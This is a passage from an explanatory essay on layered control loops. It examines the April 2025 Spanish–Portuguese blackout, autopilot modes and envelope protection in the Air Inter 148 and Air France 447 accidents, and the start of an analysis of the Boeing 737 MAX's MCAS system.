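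A power line does both at once. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage V, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current I:

Q = bV² − xI²

Here b and x are constants of the line. The voltage changes by only a few per cent, so the first term stays nearly the same, while the second falls to a quarter of its value when the current halves. A line therefore lowers the voltage when it is heavily loaded and raises it when it is lightly loaded.

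Spain had several ways to absorb the surplus, and they worked at very different speeds. The table combines the panel's findings and Bialek's with two other accounts. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, published *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). EPRI, an American research institute, published *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities with a stake in the dispute, paid for the EPRI review.

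| Means of control | How fast | Who or what acts | On 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulators on conventional generators | Continuous | Mostly automatic | Ten plants, few of them in the south |
| Tap changers, which adjust a transformer's ratio | Typically 10 to 60 s before the first step | Automatic or manual | Probably too slow for the rise |
| Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power | As long as staff need to decide and switch | Control-room staff | About 58% of capacity in use at 12:32 |
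| Starting another gas-fired plant | 1.5 hours or more | Control-room and plant staff | Due at 14:00 |
| Scheduling plants for voltage control | The day before, with later revisions | Planners | Fewest large units of any day in 2025 |

The table omits wind and solar plants because Spanish rules gave them no role in responding to voltage, although they were producing most of the power.

### The cure for the oscillations

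Voltages had been unsteady all morning. Just after 11:00 they rose by about 30 kV in five minutes at some substations, and transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two of them.

At 12:03 voltage and power flows began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and they continued for nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica traced the swing to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspects a fault in the plant's controls. At 12:19 a slower swing began, repeating about every five seconds, in which generators in Iberia sped up while those in eastern Europe slowed down, and then the reverse. Engineers know this pattern well, and the Spanish and French operators had an agreed procedure for damping it.

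The Spanish control room followed the procedure. It reconnected 400 kV lines, ten by Bialek's count, to tie the grid together more firmly. It cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW in two steps, and exports to Portugal from 2,545 MW to 2,000 MW. It also set the direct-current link with France to carry a fixed amount of power. By 12:22 the oscillations had died away.

The formula for Q shows the drawback of these measures. Every reconnected line added its own bV² and took current from its neighbours, and the lower exports reduced the current further. Cutting exports required some plants to generate less, and these were selected by price in the balancing market. Most were solar plants in the south, far from the French border, so the cut reduced the load on many lines. These plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

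The control room had also disconnected reactors because the swings had pulled the voltage down to 375 kV in places. Ten minutes later it needed them back. Staff began reconnecting them at 12:22 and asked for another gas-fired plant in Andalusia, but the one they chose needed an hour and a half to start.

None of these steps pushed voltage past its limits, and damping the oscillations was urgent. But the same lines, exports and reactors affected both oscillations and voltage, and the operators reduced the voltage margin to damp the oscillations. EPRI says that hydroelectric plants, which start quickly, often help with both problems on other grids. Spain had some available, and the public reports don't explain why the operators left them idle.

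### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

At 12:32 voltages were below 420 kV and the grid appeared stable. Over the next minute, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, partly to follow new schedules. Smaller wind and solar plants shed another 208 MW, and the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW, in part because rooftop solar panels had switched themselves off. Voltage was climbing at many points, although there had been no short circuit or broken line.

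At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), which presents the panel's earlier factual report, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, well within Spanish limits. EPRI thinks the voltage most likely rose too high on the 220 kV side because the tap changers could not keep up. For example, a transformer with its taps set for 380 kV would deliver 242 kV instead of 220 kV when its supply reached 417.9 kV. EPRI found voltage rises of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, and a typical tap changer might wait that long before making its first step.

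Nineteen seconds later, at 12:33:16, solar plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected. The last voltage reading on their connection was 434.0 kV. From 12:33:17, wind and solar plants producing another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces. Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds.

Each loss raised the voltage in two ways, by reducing the load on the lines and by removing a plant that had been absorbing reactive power. The excess voltage therefore caused its own growth, like the error in the unstable plant of the first section, but in jumps. An operator who noticed the Granada trip at once had 19 seconds before the next trip, and then about one second before the one after that.

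By 12:33:19 the frequency in Spain and Portugal was falling and their generators were slipping out of step with the rest of Europe. The link to Morocco disconnected because of low frequency, and the alternating-current lines to France followed at 12:33:21. The direct-current link disconnected last, at 12:33:24. It had kept exporting power until then because the control room had fixed its flow to damp the oscillations. The Spanish and Portuguese grids then collapsed completely.

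### Reactors that waited for a person

In that last minute and a half, about 42% of the reactor capacity was idle. To use it, someone had to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor and switch it in, and the panel concluded that there was no time. Spain was using a slow manual loop to control voltage, which could change in seconds.

Other countries have automated this job. The French operator, RTE, switches about half of its reactors and similar equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, far longer than normal, and automatic controllers switched 35 devices in quick succession. EPRI credits the controllers with helping to prevent a collapse. Red Eléctrica objects that reactors work in fixed steps and can't replace generators that adjust continuously. That is a good reason to have both, but it doesn't justify switching the reactors manually.

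The operators had also been switching equipment very often. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual actions affecting voltage that morning. One reactor in the south was connected or disconnected six times in three hours, and in one ten-minute period staff disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. Software that checks whether a grid is secure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so several actions in quick succession leave its last result out of date. No public report describes the tools in Red Eléctrica's control room, but if they were typical, staff were changing the grid faster than the software could check it, while still acting too slowly to control the voltage.

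### Plants with no voltage loop

Most Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power was a constant fraction of their active power, P. For a plant that absorbs reactive power at a power factor of 0.98,

Q absorbed = P × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.2P

Under this rule, when such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less, however high the voltage already is. EPRI puts the usual power factor settings between 0.98 and 1, and a plant set to 1 absorbs nothing, so 100 Mvar is an upper estimate for the reduction in the minute after 12:32. By the same rule, the loss of 2,010 MW in the three main trips removed up to 400 Mvar of absorption.

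A plant in voltage-control mode measures the voltage at its connection and absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, within the limits of its equipment. A solar plant's electronics can do this within seconds. EPRI (2025) notes that Spanish rules had required the capability for many years but nobody used it. Almost every other grid with a large share of renewables had abandoned fixed power factors ten to twenty years earlier. Portugal, where renewable plants help control voltage, had no disconnections before 12:33:18 and lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's.

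That left the conventional generators, which did have to control voltage, but some of them fell short. A generator complied with the rule if it met its target in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss three of the twelve. The whole collapse, from 12:32:00 to 12:33:24, could have fitted between two samples. The panel found that the rule did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and that owners faced no penalty for missing the target.

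### The margin above 435 kV

Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. The panel's presentation, citing the Spanish regulator, describes such voltages as occasional, while EPRI understood the regulator to permit them continuously. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants could therefore legally disconnect once the voltage passed the permitted maximum, and the others had a margin of only 5 kV.

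When the voltage rises 15 kV in 30 seconds, it crosses a 5 kV margin in 10 seconds. A limit of 420 kV would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kV, which takes 30 or 40 seconds to cross at that rate. A person would still struggle to act in that time, but an automatic reactor could. The lower limit also makes operators intervene earlier, while the voltage is still changing slowly.

In practice, some plants lacked even this small margin. The panel found overvoltage protection set below the required thresholds, and relays that disconnected immediately when a short delay might have let a brief peak pass.

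A warning had come six days earlier, on the evening of 22 April, when voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places, and some grid users disconnected. Nobody has published a full report on that event.

### Load shedding that raised the voltage

Spain and Portugal had automatic load shedding like the system that cut off British customers in 2019. When frequency fell, the relays disconnected pumps and then customers, as designed. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines and removes motors that absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises and more generators disconnect. The frequency then falls further and the relays cut off more customers.

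It is uncertain how much harm the shedding did. Bialek includes it in the chain of causes, while EPRI and, according to Enlit World, the Spanish government's inquiry conclude only that it may have made the overvoltage worse. The peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid when the shedding began, so the shedding probably hastened a collapse that was under way.

More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either, because rising voltage drove the cascade. The panel's simulations, also cited in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), indicate that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

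### Who should have prevented it

Red Eléctrica (2025) blames the generators, arguing that some plants disconnected when they should have stayed on and that conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as they were required to. When the panel's final report appeared, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it had not failed. It pointed to simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout does not happen if the conventional plants absorb more reactive power. It also noted that operators must prepare for any single failure, but that there were at least nine wrongful disconnections.

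The simulations are good evidence that compliant generators would have been enough to stop the cascade, but they don't rule out other remedies. The panel found that a larger reserve of reactive power could also have stopped it. The count of nine is a weaker argument, because one rise in voltage set off the disconnections one after another, so they were hardly independent failures. Britain's operator made a similar defence in 2019, when it counted linked losses separately.

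The utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Their association, aelēc, commissioned a study from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC. According to Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025), the study attributes the blackout to too little capacity for absorbing reactive power and to poor management of the grid. One planning decision supports this view. A generator in Andalusia scheduled for the whole of 28 April became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but judged in the morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

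In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, control room staff discuss a shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south and mention the market's price order as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether the staff believed they had the authority to override that order.

The panel had no mandate to assign liability and found no single cause. It lists the generators' shortfall alongside the fixed power factors, manual reactors, thin margin and faulty protection settings. This account is more convincing than either side's, because Red Eléctrica's own defence shows a gap between the layers. The company says it planned each day on the assumption that every generator would obey the rules. According to pv magazine, its operators had no live view of the difference between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. The slow layer therefore depended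 on compliance in the fast layer that operators could not check in time.

### New rules and slow penalties

The panel recommended that generators use voltage-control mode wherever possible, that operators automate their reactors, and that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit. Its recommendations, which are voluntary, also include tighter checks on protection settings, smoother changes in plants' output, and defence schemes that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

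Spain has begun to make the most important change, which is to let its grid operator call on renewable plants to control voltage. The operator could not do this before the blackout. EPRI's 2025 presentation gave the last quarter of that year as the planned start, and Bialek confirms that Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising plants to do it.

Enforcement is taking longer. In April 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and many power companies. Three of the CNMC's staff had sat on the expert panel, and the CNMC itself had confirmed the 435 kV limit. *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (El Español, 2026) reports that only three cases involve "very serious" charges, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. The first proposed fines, in December 2026, concern minor infringements with a ceiling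 of €600,000, according to *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (Qué!, 2026). *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027, almost two years after the blackout, and has left Red Eléctrica's until last.

The CNMC has also criticised how Red Eléctrica coordinated the restoration of supply. Several attempts to restart parts of the grid from local power stations failed, and the regulator has warned that nobody has fully tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

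Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that the regulator cut the company's incentive payment for operating the grid in 2025 by 84%, partly because it had used so much more gas-fired generation to stabilise the system. Gas-fired plants are among the few in Spain that control voltage continuously. Until enough renewable plants do the same, rewarding Red Eléctrica for using fewer gas-fired plants may hinder efforts to fix voltage control.

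## The airliner: commanding fast loops through setpoints, limits and modes

Spain's solar plants had electronics that could have helped hold the voltage down, but they ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Hundreds of companies choose such settings on a grid, and they may leave them unchanged for years. In an airliner, two pilots choose the settings at one panel, sometimes several times in a few minutes, so it is easier to see in a cockpit than in a control room how a slow loop commands a fast one.

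### From the airline's office to the elevator

A modern airliner has at least five nested loops. The response times below are rough figures for a large jet.

| Loop | What it controls | What it receives from above | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Angles of the elevators, ailerons and other control surfaces | A surface angle | About 0.1 s |
| Flight-control computers | Attitude, and how sharply the flight path curves | Pitch and roll commands, from a pilot or the autopilot | About 1 s |
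| Autopilot and autothrust | Altitude, heading, speed, rate of climb or descent | Targets and modes | About 10 s |
| Flight management system | The route, with a speed and height for each part of it | A flight plan | Minutes |
| Airline planning | Which aircraft flies where, with which crew and how much fuel | A timetable and a budget | Hours to months |

Pilots can intervene at several levels of this stack. They can load a flight plan, select targets for the autopilot, or disconnect it and use the stick. On the Airbus A330, even the stick normally works through computers. Pulling it back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, and the computers work out the elevator angle, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

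The airline's planners influence the lower loops through very few numbers. One is the cost index, which weighs the cost of flying time against the cost of fuel. A higher value saves time but burns more fuel. Air Inter, a French domestic airline, specified a cost index of 55. On a flight from Lyon in January 1992, that value gave a cruising speed of 327 knots, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

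Suppose an air traffic controller clears an Airbus A320 to descend from 18,000 feet to 5,000. The pilot dials 5,000 into the flight control unit, the panel below the windscreen, and chooses a descent mode. In open descent, the autothrust brings the engines to idle and the autopilot adjusts the pitch to hold the speed, so the rate of descent is whatever results. In vertical-speed mode, the autopilot adjusts the pitch to hold a rate of descent the pilot has chosen, and the autothrust holds the speed.

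Either way, the autopilot sends a command to the flight-control computers, which calculate an elevator angle, and the actuators move the elevators to that angle. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to a capture mode that levels the aircraft off, and then to a mode that holds the altitude.

The controller supplied a setpoint, the pilot selected a mode, and the aircraft's designers had already built in limits on pitch and speed. An outer loop can command an inner one through setpoints, modes and limits, but each conveys only part of what a person intends.

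### What a setpoint leaves out

A setpoint such as "5,000 feet" doesn't specify how quickly to get there, or why. It also depends on a reference that both sides must share, since an altimeter measures height from air pressure. On the flight from Lyon, the captain set the altimeter to 1008 hectopascals instead of 1005. Near the ground, each hectopascal corresponds to about 27 feet, so the aircraft would have flown about 80 feet lower than its altimeter showed. The co-pilot noticed and corrected the setting.

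Nor does a setpoint convey what to sacrifice when the aircraft can't meet all its targets. Climbing and accelerating both use the thrust left over after drag. For an aircraft of weight W, thrust T, drag D, speed V and height h, in still air,

(T − D)/W = (1/V) dh/dt + (1/g) dV/dt

If thrust exceeds drag by 5% of the weight, the aircraft can climb at a 5% gradient at a steady speed, or stay level and accelerate at 0.05g, but it can't do both. A pilot who asks for both leaves the controller to set the priority.

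Karlsson (2024), in *Development and Flight Testing of an Automatic Flight Control System*, describes a system with a preset priority between speed and climb. Its flight-path loop sends force commands to the inner loop and the autothrust, and divides the available energy between climbing and accelerating. Near the edge of the safe speed range, it favours acceleration, so the aircraft loses some climb before it loses a safe speed. Flight tests in 2016 on a Diamond DA42, a small twin-engined aircraft, required no major changes to the controller.

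### Limits that yield and limits that don't

A limit rules out some commands or states and allows the rest. An airliner's most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift grows with this angle up to a point, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls.

When everything is working, the A330's flight-control computers follow a set of rules called normal law. According to the BEA, the aircraft can't stall under these rules even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The rules also limit pitch, bank, load factor and speed. Engineers call this flight envelope protection.

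A pilot cannot override the Airbus limits by pulling harder. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when a pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep banking. The Airbus design lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull back as far as possible without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling, while Boeing's lets the pilot act in situations the designers didn't foresee, including when a limit acts on a false measurement.

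This happened on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321, in November 2014. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen in position, so the computers calculated that a stall was near and lowered the nose. (A faulty sensor reading also set off MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.) The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled it, and the crew later removed the protection by switching off part of the air-data system. They still had decision authority over the limit, but to use it they had to work out which switch would help.

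### The reference governor

Another way to enforce a limit is to adjust the setpoint before the inner loop receives it. A reference governor does this at regular intervals. If r is the setpoint that the outer loop requests and v is the one that the governor applies, the update rule is

v_new = v_old + κ(r − v_old), with κ between 0 and 1

The governor uses a model of the inner loop to predict what would happen if it held v_new constant from now on. It picks the largest κ for which the prediction never crosses a limit. If κ = 1, the request passes unchanged, and if κ = 0, the old setpoint stays. The old setpoint has passed this test before, so keeping it is safe, provided the model is accurate and disturbances stay within the range the designer allowed for.

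A simple altitude loop might set the climb rate, in feet per minute, to five times the gap in feet between the aircraft and the applied setpoint. The aircraft is level at 5,000 feet, the pilot requests 9,000, and the climb limit is 2,000 feet per minute. If the governor passed on the full request, the loop would command a climb of 20,000 feet per minute. The largest gap that respects the limit is 400 feet, so the governor applies a setpoint of 5,400 feet, which makes κ = 0.1. One second later the aircraft has climbed 32 feet, and the governor raises the applied setpoint to 5,432. It keeps the setpoint about 400 feet ahead of the aircraft for just under two minutes, until the aircraft passes 8,600 feet and the applied setpoint reaches 9,000.

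This loop never overshoots, so checking the climb rate at the start is enough. A loop that overshoots needs a longer prediction. Suppose a bank-angle loop overshoots by 16%, as the car in the first section did at kτ = 1, and the limit is 33 degrees. A request for 30 degrees from level flight would take the bank angle to almost 35, so the governor would apply about 28.4 degrees first and the rest later.

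A governor requires no redesign of the inner loop, and it lets a person request anything without breaking a limit. But it still sends a mistaken request to the inner loop if the request is within the limits.

### One number with two meanings: Air Inter Flight 148

Air Inter Flight 148, an A320 flying from Lyon with 96 people aboard, was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud on the evening of 20 January 1992. The captain had planned a 3.3-degree final descent.

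The A320's autopilot could hold either an angle of descent, in flight path angle (FPA) mode, or a rate of descent, in vertical speed (VS) mode. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window, which showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as 3.3 and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as 33.

The rate of descent that goes with an angle γ is the ground speed times tan γ. At 137 knots, which is 13,870 feet per minute,

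13,870 × tan 3.3° ≈ 800 feet per minute

In VS mode the same two digits command

33 × 100 = 3,300 feet per minute

This is about four times as fast. The aircraft began its descent from 5,000 feet at the correct distance from the airport and settled at 3,300 feet per minute. Fifty-eight seconds after the descent began, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. On the normal path it would have been at 4,300 feet, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived.

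The investigating commission did not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. It considered two explanations "quite probable". In one, the pilots thought they were in FPA mode, because they had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. In the other, they knew they were in VS mode but dialled the digits from the briefing without thinking about the units. A fault in the flight control unit was possible but unlikely. One such unit did corrupt selected values eight months later, but that was the only known case in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying.

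Several features of the panel made a mix-up easier. The mode button was in the middle and the knob was some way to the right, next to an identical button that switched the altitude display to metres. The letters naming the mode were a third the size of the digits. The main flight display showed the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected rate or angle of descent, so pilots could not check that value there as they had been trained to.

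The button also changed the steering mode, since VS was paired with steering by compass heading and FPA with following a track over the ground. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to the FPA pair before the final turn. But the controller was giving the crew compass headings, and the commission thought the captain might have delayed the switch to make them easier to follow. That sensible choice about steering would have left the aircraft in the wrong vertical mode.

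Other crews made such errors too. From reported incidents, the commission estimated that crews failed to notice one for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours, which would mean about 14 cases in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992.

If either of the likelier explanations is right, the inner loop worked correctly, because the autopilot received a target of 3,300 feet per minute and held it with almost no error. The automatic limits didn't intervene either. At that flap setting, the autopilot would have abandoned the selected rate only at 204 knots, and the aircraft was flying at about 190.

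The crew had time to intervene. The rate of descent passed 1,000 feet per minute 44 seconds before the crash, and the descent-rate display turned amber a few seconds later. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the speed was rising and extended the airbrakes, which addressed the speed but not its cause. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and neither called the height checks that the procedure required. They had flown the A320 for only 162 and 61 hours. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism cites statistics showing that accidents peak when pilots have about 250 hours on a new type.

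A ground proximity warning system might have alerted the crew, but Air Inter had none. The airline had tested early versions in 1976 and 1977 and rejected them because of false alarms, some of which its own fast approaches would have caused. France did not require the system. The commission thought that a crew with suitable procedures would very likely have responded to a warning, but it did not conclude that the system would have prevented the crash.

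Air Inter fitted the warning system to its whole fleet in 1992, and France made it compulsory the next year. In April 1992 the airline also stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320. The commission recommended showing the selected rate or angle on the main flight display and making the window unambiguous. Airbus changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits. If a pilot dials 33 in VS mode, the window now shows 3300, so a pilot who looks at it should notice the mistake under either explanation.

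### Handing back the fast loop: Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and two co-pilots were at the controls. At ten past two in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed.

The flight-control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the other two. If those two also disagree, or if the chosen value falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to a simpler set of rules called alternate law. On Flight 447, the airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The table is based on BEA's report.

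| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand airspeed becomes valid again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning starts; the pilot flying selects full thrust and continues to raise the nose |
| About 97 s | The captain returns; soon afterwards the stall warning stops |
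| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The autothrust also disconnected, so the pilot had to take over more than one loop. In roll, the stick now moved the ailerons directly instead of commanding a roll rate, and the pilot at first moved it almost from stop to stop. The limit on the angle of attack was also gone, leaving only a warning. This happened at high altitude, where the margin below a stall warning is small. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers the warning.

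Raising the nose used up that margin. The aircraft slowed as it climbed about 3,000 feet. If thrust balanced drag, that climb would reduce a true airspeed of 461 knots by about 80 knots.

The emergency did not require fast reactions. For a short period without airspeed, the crew mainly needed to hold a known pitch and thrust, and the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. In 13 similar events that BEA studied on A330s and A340s, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents.

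The investigators listed among the causes the pilot's inappropriate control inputs, the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and their failure to recognise the stall. According to the report, as quoted by Flightglobal, the excessive inputs resulted from startle and "emotional shock", made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year or so. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the crew may have thought the stall warning was false, or that the airframe was shaking because they were flying too fast.

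Two automatic systems may have misled the crew further. One was the flight director, which draws bars on the display to show a pilot how to steer towards the current targets. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings disagreed and came back automatically whenever two of the readings matched. They returned in heading mode, which the crew had selected two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and in vertical-speed mode, which nobody had selected. If the aircraft is climbing, vertical-speed mode can direct the pilot to keep climbing. BEA concluded that the bars might have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing.

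The stall warning also stopped when it was most needed. Its designers had made it ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because slow air can't turn the sensors reliably and could cause false alarms. After sounding continuously for 54 seconds, the warning went silent because the measured speeds had fallen too low, although the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Anyone relying on the warning was now getting feedback with the wrong sign, as with the reversed cruise control in the first section.

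The autopilot, autothrust and stall protection all depended on airspeed, so the sensor failure disabled them together. The pilots had to take over the fast loop just when their instruments were least reliable, and without the limit that would have contained their mistakes. On Lufthansa 1829, the protection stayed on and acted on bad data. Whenever sensors disagree, designers have to choose between losing the protection and risking that it acts on bad data, unless they can find another measurement that doesn't share the fault.

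The European regulator ordered airlines to replace the type of pitot probe the aircraft carried. The BEA's 41 recommendations included more training in manual flying at high altitude, a study of whether to show pilots the angle of attack, and reviews of when the flight director should return and how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds. Since March 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise full stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator.

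### What practice preserves

Both crews had to notice something that automation normally handled, and later experiments suggest that pilots commonly struggle to do this. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed, altitude and heading much more than the labels that show the autopilot's mode. They often failed to check modes they had just selected, and missed changes the automation made by itself. Small labels therefore give weak protection against mode confusion, even among experienced crews.

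Manual flying skills fade unevenly. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots hand-fly a simulator approach without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots and found that their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The two studies used different samples and tasks, so their results don't conflict. The pilots of Flight 447 needed both to interpret their instruments and to handle the aircraft gently.

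Rehearsing emergencies helps pilots less if they know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that included a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as they are in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when a stall came unexpectedly. An airline can let its pilots fly by hand more often, as the US regulator has advised since 2013, but they will mostly do so in good weather with every instrument working. This keeps their handling accurate but gives them little practice at taking over unexpectedly.

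## The Boeing 737 MAX: a fast loop whose small steps added up

Pilots can practise taking over from an automatic system only if they know it exists. Few Boeing 737 MAX pilots had heard of MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, when Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had limited the size of each push but not the total of repeated pushes.

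### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the heavier feel, and without it the aircraft would not meet the rules, according to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash.

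MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces along the stabiliser's rear edge. They also trim the aircraft, using switches on the control wheel to adjust the stabiliser itself so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a steady pull on the column. A cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, where 0 is fully nose-down and about 4 is level.

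On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any electric nose-down trim. But MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, because pilots are usually doing so when an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing therefore disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active, so pulling back, a pilot's natural response to a falling nose, no longer stopped the stabiliser.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

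In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the stabiliser needed to move further at low speed, where the tail has less effect. The stabiliser can tilt only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level. Starting from level, MCAS would have needed seven uncorrected activations to tilt it that far under the old limit, but only two under the new one.

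A single sensor could set this off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side.

KNKT traces this choice to a hazard rating. Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", one step below "hazardous". A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours and does not require the most detailed fault analysis. A hazardous one must be rarer than once in ten million hours, which generally means using two sensors. The simulator tests behind the rating covered a movement of 0.6 degrees at high speed, but not 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger movement but did not update all the safety documents, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

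According to Boeing's records, the stall warning on 737s had activated during or soon after take-off 25 times in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. That suggests a rate of about once in ten million hours, which is easily acceptable for a failure rated "major" but borderline for one rated "hazardous". The case for using one sensor therefore depended on the failure's rating, which in turn depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do.

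### Five seconds, then again

On Flight 610 the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. With the flaps up, MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, which would take about nine seconds to cover the full 2.5 degrees. When a pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped and the stabiliser moved back. But using the switch also reset MCAS, because Boeing assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command from the stabiliser's current position.

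Suppose that MCAS moves the stabiliser down by m degrees in each round and the crew trims it back by p. If it starts at s₀, its position after n rounds is

s_n = s₀ − n(m − p)

Boeing had limited the size of each command but not the number of commands, so the stabiliser would keep moving towards the stop whenever the crew undid less than the full command. If a crew started at 5.4 units and undid 80% of every full command, the stabiliser would end each round half a degree closer to the stop and reach it on the seventh command. In one exchange on Flight 610, eight seconds of trimming moved the stabiliser 1.6 degrees, or 0.2 degrees per second. If this crew trimmed at that rate, the stabiliser would reach the stop in about two and a half minutes. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, it would reach the stop on the 41st command, after about six and a half minutes. The smaller limit would have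 given the crew more time, but it would not have limited the total movement.

KNKT lists three ways the pilots could keep the steps from adding up. They could leave the trim switches alone, so that MCAS would not reset. They could undo every MCAS command completely. Or they could cut power to the trim motor with switches beside the thrust levers.

On Flight 610, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, about once every 15 seconds. The captain came close to undoing every command and kept the stabiliser mostly above 5 units, then asked the co-pilot to take over. The published excerpts from the cockpit recording include no warning about the trim. The table shows the stabiliser's position from just after the handover, when it was at 5.4 units.

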